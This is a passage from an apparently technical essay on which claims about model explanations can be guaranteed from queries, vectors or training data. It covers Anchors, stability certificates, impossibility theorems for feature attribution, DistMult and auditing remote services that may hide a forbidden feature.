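An explanation usually rates many words, and each rating has its own 5% risk of a large error. With 20 independent ratings, the chance of at least one large error could be as high as 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the risk allowed for each rating by 20. That gives ln(800)/0.005 = 1,336.9, so 1,337 samples cover all 20 words. The words can share these samples if each rating is an average over all the masks, as RELAX's pixel ratings are. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of ratings, so 2,903 masks cover all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photo. RELAX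 uses 3,000, which is enough if the similarities lie between 0 and 1.

Estimating differences takes more samples. Suppose a word's rating is the average change in score when the word goes from hidden to visible. Each change can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so the number of samples needed for 20 words quadruples to 5,348, and each sample takes two queries. Any two estimated ratings more than 0.10 apart are then in the right order, with 95% confidence.

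Hoeffding's inequality bounds only sampling error. It holds even for perturbations that no user would send. A model can also behave differently on perturbed inputs than on ordinary ones, so a bound for perturbed inputs may not hold for ordinary ones.

### Anchors

Sampling can also support the claim that a few features are enough to fix a model's answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule, such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'", under which the prediction almost always stays the same. They define the precision of a rule A for an input x as

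precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) )

where f is the model's prediction and z is a random perturbation of x that satisfies A. For text, the perturbations replace other words with random words of the same part of speech, with a preference for words that have similar embeddings. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95, and the method aims to establish this with 95% confidence. The search works as follows:

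1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more feature of x.
3. Query perturbed inputs until it is clear, to within a set tolerance, which ten extended rules have the highest precision.
4. For each promising rule, keep sampling until a confidence bound shows that its precision is above or below 0.95.
5. If several rules pass, return the one with the largest coverage, which is the share of all perturbations that satisfy it.

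*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) presented an earlier version of the method that used Hoeffding's inequality to compare rules. The later version uses bounds that adapt to the observed precision and usually need fewer queries.

The method would work for an encoder if the prediction were, for example, that a hotel listing ranks first for "budget accommodation". If either "cheap" or "inexpensive" were enough to keep the listing in first place, each word would be an anchor by itself, so two correct explanations of the same prediction could have no words in common.

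People seem to understand anchors well. In a study of 26 students, those who had seen one anchor correctly predicted the model's answers to new inputs 93% to 100% of the time across four tasks, compared with 57% to 98% after one LIME explanation. They could answer "I don't know", and did so more often with anchors. This was usually the right choice, because anchors often apply to few inputs. For a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, the average anchor applied to 1.1% of test cases.

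The guarantee depends on the choice of perturbations. To explain why an image classifier recognised a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and pasted other pictures over the rest, producing images of beagles underwater and with human bodies. High precision on such images may not imply high precision on ordinary photos, and they list realistic perturbations as an open problem.

A rule can even pass the test while leaving out the only word that matters. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that Anchors can ignore a word that appears too many times in a text, even when the classifier is a simple if-then rule. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive whenever it contains "great". The review contains the word five times, and each perturbation replaces each copy with probability one half. At least one copy survives in 31 of 32 perturbations on average, so the prediction stays positive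 about 97% of the time even with an empty rule, which therefore passes the test and gives an explanation that names no words.

The 95% confidence may also be overstated. The published outline uses the same allowance for error in every round of the search, so over several rounds the chance that some unsuitable rule passes could exceed 5%. Dividing the allowance among the rounds would fix this but require a few more queries.

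*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) equates an anchor's precision with what it calls local sufficiency. It treats consistency as a separate property with no immediate relation to precision. Consistency is whether all inputs that receive the same anchor also receive the same prediction. An anchor also doesn't show that its features are necessary, as in the example of the two hotel words.

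### Stability certificates

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) call an explanation stable if adding further features never changes the prediction. Their opening example is an explanation that fails this test. An image classifier recognises a goldfish in a photo, and still does when given only the quarter of the image that SHAP rates highest. Adding one more patch of the photo changes the prediction to axolotl.

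Checking this directly is out of the question for most images. If an explanation keeps 16 of 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to add some of the other 48, or about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore replace the classifier with a smoothed version, which averages the original's outputs over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. Adding a feature affects only the masks that keep it, so it can change the average probability of a class by at most λ. In the worst case, the leading class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ. The prediction is therefore safe for at least

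(leading probability − runner-up's probability) / (2λ)

added features. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 0.25, this is 1.6, so the certificate covers any one extra patch. Even a perfect lead of 1 would cover only two. To certify a single added feature, λ can't exceed one half, which means hiding at least half the features on average.

The certificate has no exceptions within its radius. It also has no sampling error, because Xue and colleagues arrange the masks so that 64 queries, and sometimes as few as 16, give the exact average. But it applies only to the smoothed model. An outsider can build one from queries alone, but the company's search results still come from the original model, whose answer may well change from goldfish to axolotl. Smoothing also reduces accuracy, especially at small λ. The certified radius is usually an underestimate, too. When Xue and colleagues searched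 for additions that changed the smoothed model's answer, they often found none until about half the image had been restored.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, test the original model and accept some uncertainty in return. They estimate the stability rate, which is the probability that the prediction survives the addition of up to r randomly chosen features. Hoeffding's inequality again gives 738 queries for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. If no sampled addition changes the prediction, even fewer are enough:

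N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

After 59 unchanged predictions, an outsider can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions change the answer.

Jin and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they call this certifying hard stability, their term for an explanation that no addition within the radius can break. In their image tests, explanations keep 49 of 196 patches, so there are 10,879 ways to add at most two of the remaining 147. A 5% failure rate would allow 543 of them to change the prediction. Almost all the 10,879 additions involve two patches, so the model could change its answer after every addition of a single patch and still have a stability rate of 0.986. With a radius this small, an outsider could query all 10,879 cases and know for certain. Checking additions of up to three patches would take about 530,000 queries, which makes sampling more attractive.

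Stability doesn't imply faithfulness either. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation citing the entire input is perfectly stable, because nothing is left to add.

### The impossibility theorem

The most common explanation of an input is a list of ratings, one for each feature. Many rating methods provably satisfy certain axioms. Completeness requires the ratings to add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. Linearity requires that, if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each rating depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that such properties are theorems about a method, not hypotheses about a particular dataset or architecture. This makes them appealing to someone who can't see the model's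 internals.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how little these axioms guarantee. Their paper appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024. The main idea is visible in a model with one feature, v, whose baseline value is 0 and whose actual value is 1. Consider two models:

| v | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
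| Output of model B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Completeness requires a rating of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for both A and B. But raising v slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, so a user who takes a positive rating to mean "more of this feature would help" is wrong about B.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers any test that uses only a complete and linear rating to decide between two ways the output might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling. In the worst case over models, the test's success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves, with 0.5 on each. To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models that behave differently near the input but get the same rating, because they also differ further away, where the difference affects only the baseline.

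The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include some values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that behaviour near the input barely restricts behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy the second assumption, so the theorem applies to the pixels of an image encoder.

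DistMult doesn't satisfy it, because its score is linear in the head's vector. With a baseline of zero, Ana's two coordinates each contribute 2 to France's score. Dividing these contributions by the coordinates, 1 and 2, gives the correct slopes, 2 and 1. The ratings are entirely reliable, although no reader can interpret the coordinates.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover words that an explainer only hides or shows, since Bilodeau and colleagues require features with more than a few possible values. Ratings of such words can still mislead. In the hotel example, "cheap" and "inexpensive" each have a Shapley value of 0.20, but removing either one lowers the similarity by only 0.02. In another text, two words with independent effects could also have Shapley values of 0.20, and removing either would lower the similarity by 0.20.

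The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the ratings are more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, then used the ratings to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the trained models may have been fairly simple, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. So the worst case seems to be a reasonable guide to practice, at least for these two questions.

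A better reply is to ask the model directly. To find out whether raising a feature raises the output, an outsider can raise it and look. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries will detect sensitivity to a feature if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 when a feature moves by up to 0.05. Their formula for a single feature gives

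1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)⁵ = 0.92

so five queries detect the sensitivity 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten features together, such as the pixels of a watermark, the number rises to about 20,000, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. The limit on steepness also has to come from somewhere. Anyone who has DistMult's vectors can calculate it, but queries can't establish it for an unknown network.

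*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone allows. Gradients rule out nothing if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny change to the function near the input can give the gradient any value there without affecting its predictions elsewhere. SHAP values rule out nothing if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree has limited depth.

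Günther and colleagues show that, for trees of any depth, an anchor is informative only if its precision is exactly 1, which sampling can't establish. If the precision is 0.95, any finite set of other inputs could all be exceptions. Such an anchor can still be useful, because someone who applies it to new perturbations drawn in the same way will be right 95% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues promise only that average, whereas Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation proves about particular inputs.

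In both studies, the guarantee comes mostly from what the user already knows about the model. Learning that a model is DistMult may therefore help an outsider more than thousands of extra queries.

A separate limit applies to rankings meant to hold for more than one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If one training run relies mainly on "born in Tokyo" and another mainly on "lives in Tokyo", a faithful ranking has to change between runs. This does not limit an outsider who wants to explain one finished model.

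### Which fact was in the data?

Queries cannot settle every claim about training data, however many are made, and DistMult provides a simple proof. Suppose a graph contains either (Ana, mentor_of, Ben) or (Ben, mentor_of, Ana), and is otherwise the same. DistMult ignores direction, so it always gives the two facts the same score, and the scores cannot show which one the graph contains.

Suppose also that the developers make false triples by replacing the head and the tail with every other entity, without checking the results against the graph. The loss depends only on the scores of the true and false triples, perhaps with a penalty on large coordinates. If Cleo is the only other person, the uncertain fact adds three scores to the loss:

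| Treated as | If Ana mentored Ben | If Ben mentored Ana | Score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (Ana, mentor_of, Ben) | (Ben, mentor_of, Ana) | s₁ |
| False | (Cleo, mentor_of, Ben) | (Ben, mentor_of, Cleo) | s₂ |
| False | (Ana, mentor_of, Cleo) | (Cleo, mentor_of, Ana) | s₃ |

Each row contains a triple and its mirror image, which have equal scores whatever the vectors are. The loss and its derivatives are therefore the same functions of the vectors in both cases. If both training runs start from the same random vectors and take the facts in the same order, they make identical updates and end with identical vectors.

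Any explainer that uses only these vectors must give the same answer in both cases. If it cites (Ana, mentor_of, Ben), it is right when Ana was the mentor and wrong when Ben was. If the two cases are equally likely, no such explainer can be right more than half the time, however many scores it computes.

The result also holds if the developers draw false triples at random, as long as they replace heads and tails equally often. Two runs may differ, but any given set of vectors is equally likely with either graph. The proof fails if the developers replace only tails, because the false triple would then be (Ana, mentor_of, Cleo) in one case and (Ben, mentor_of, Cleo) in the other, and these generally have different scores.

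TransE and ComplEx can give a fact and its reverse different scores, so their vectors may contain evidence of which one was in the training data. But a high score can't prove that a fact was there, because developers train these models to also give high scores to true facts that are missing from the data.

Someone with access to the training facts can look up who mentored whom, but other ambiguities remain. If the graph contains both a fact and its mirror image, as WN18RR often does, DistMult has the same loss whichever one is deleted, so no test based on retraining could favour one over the other. If an explainer cites only one, the choice is arbitrary.

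Even an outsider who has the facts may be unable to tell whether France would have ranked first in the original run without the Lyon fact. New runs vary with the random seed, so they show only what usually happens. Because of the rescaling problem, a gradient method can also select different facts for two models that give identical scores.

### When the provider supplies the explanation

So far the outsider has computed the explanation, but many people receive one from the company that made the decision. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) describes an argument that separates cooperative settings, in which both sides want an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where it sees little value in trying to guarantee good explanations. For instance, a lender that has refused a loan may prefer not to reveal its actual reason, because applicants who knew it could make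 small changes to get a different result.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a user who sees one decision and one explanation from a remote service cannot tell whether the service used a feature it wants to hide. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. The user can check that the explanation is true of them and fits the decision, but an acceptable-looking explanation that leaves out the hidden feature always exists.

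Comparing several decisions can reveal that a service relies on a hidden feature. If two applicants are identical in every legitimate feature but get different decisions, the service must have used something else. Every service that relies on a hidden feature has at least one such pair, but finding one may require searching all possible inputs.

Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard it is to find a contradiction, using 30 neural networks trained on records of 1,000 bank customers. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign nationality as the forbidden features. Replacing all four with another customer's values changed the decision in 4.25% of tests, and replacing only one changed it in 0.27% to 2.27%. They calculate that a user would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. If the tests are independent, 107 would be enough, since 0.9575¹⁰⁷ is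 just under 0.01. Either number is manageable for a regulator but not for a single applicant, and a provider could limit how many queries it accepts. Finding no contradiction proves very little, because a service might use the forbidden features more rarely than these networks did.

The same test would work for a search engine built on an encoder. Without any explanation from the provider, an auditor could submit two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare their similarity to a job advertisement. Someone who holds the vectors and the score function is in a stronger position, because they can compute every score themselves and would only have to trust that the company uses the same vectors in practice.

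The table lists the main claims an outsider might want to make, the access each one needs, and how strong the resulting guarantee is.

| Claim | Access needed | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One answer outscores another, or removing a word lowers the similarity by 0.02 | Score queries | Exact for the inputs queried |
| One answer outscores another for every vector in some region | Vectors and score function | Proof, if the formula is simple enough |
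| A feature has a certain average effect over random perturbations | Score queries | Within a chosen margin, at a chosen confidence |
| A few features are enough to fix the answer (Anchors) | Score queries | High confidence for most perturbations, with exceptions allowed |
| No small addition to the cited features changes the answer | Score queries | Certain for a smoothed model; for the original, only that few additions do so, unless the outsider checks them all |
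| Raising a feature raises the output, judged from its SHAP or integrated-gradients rating | Score queries for SHAP, gradients for integrated gradients | No better than guessing in the worst case, for rich classes of models |
| The data contained (a, r, b) and not (b, r, a), for DistMult with a loss that treats heads and tails alike | Training facts | Certain with the facts, no better than guessing without them |
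| The prediction would usually fail without a given fact | Training recipe | Statistical, and only for new models trained in the same way |
| A fact's recorded updates account for the prediction (Gradient Rollback) | Training record | A limit on the expected error, which an estimate of zero also meets |
| A remote provider did not use a hidden feature | Score queries on matched pairs | One contradictory pair disproves it; only an exhaustive search proves it |
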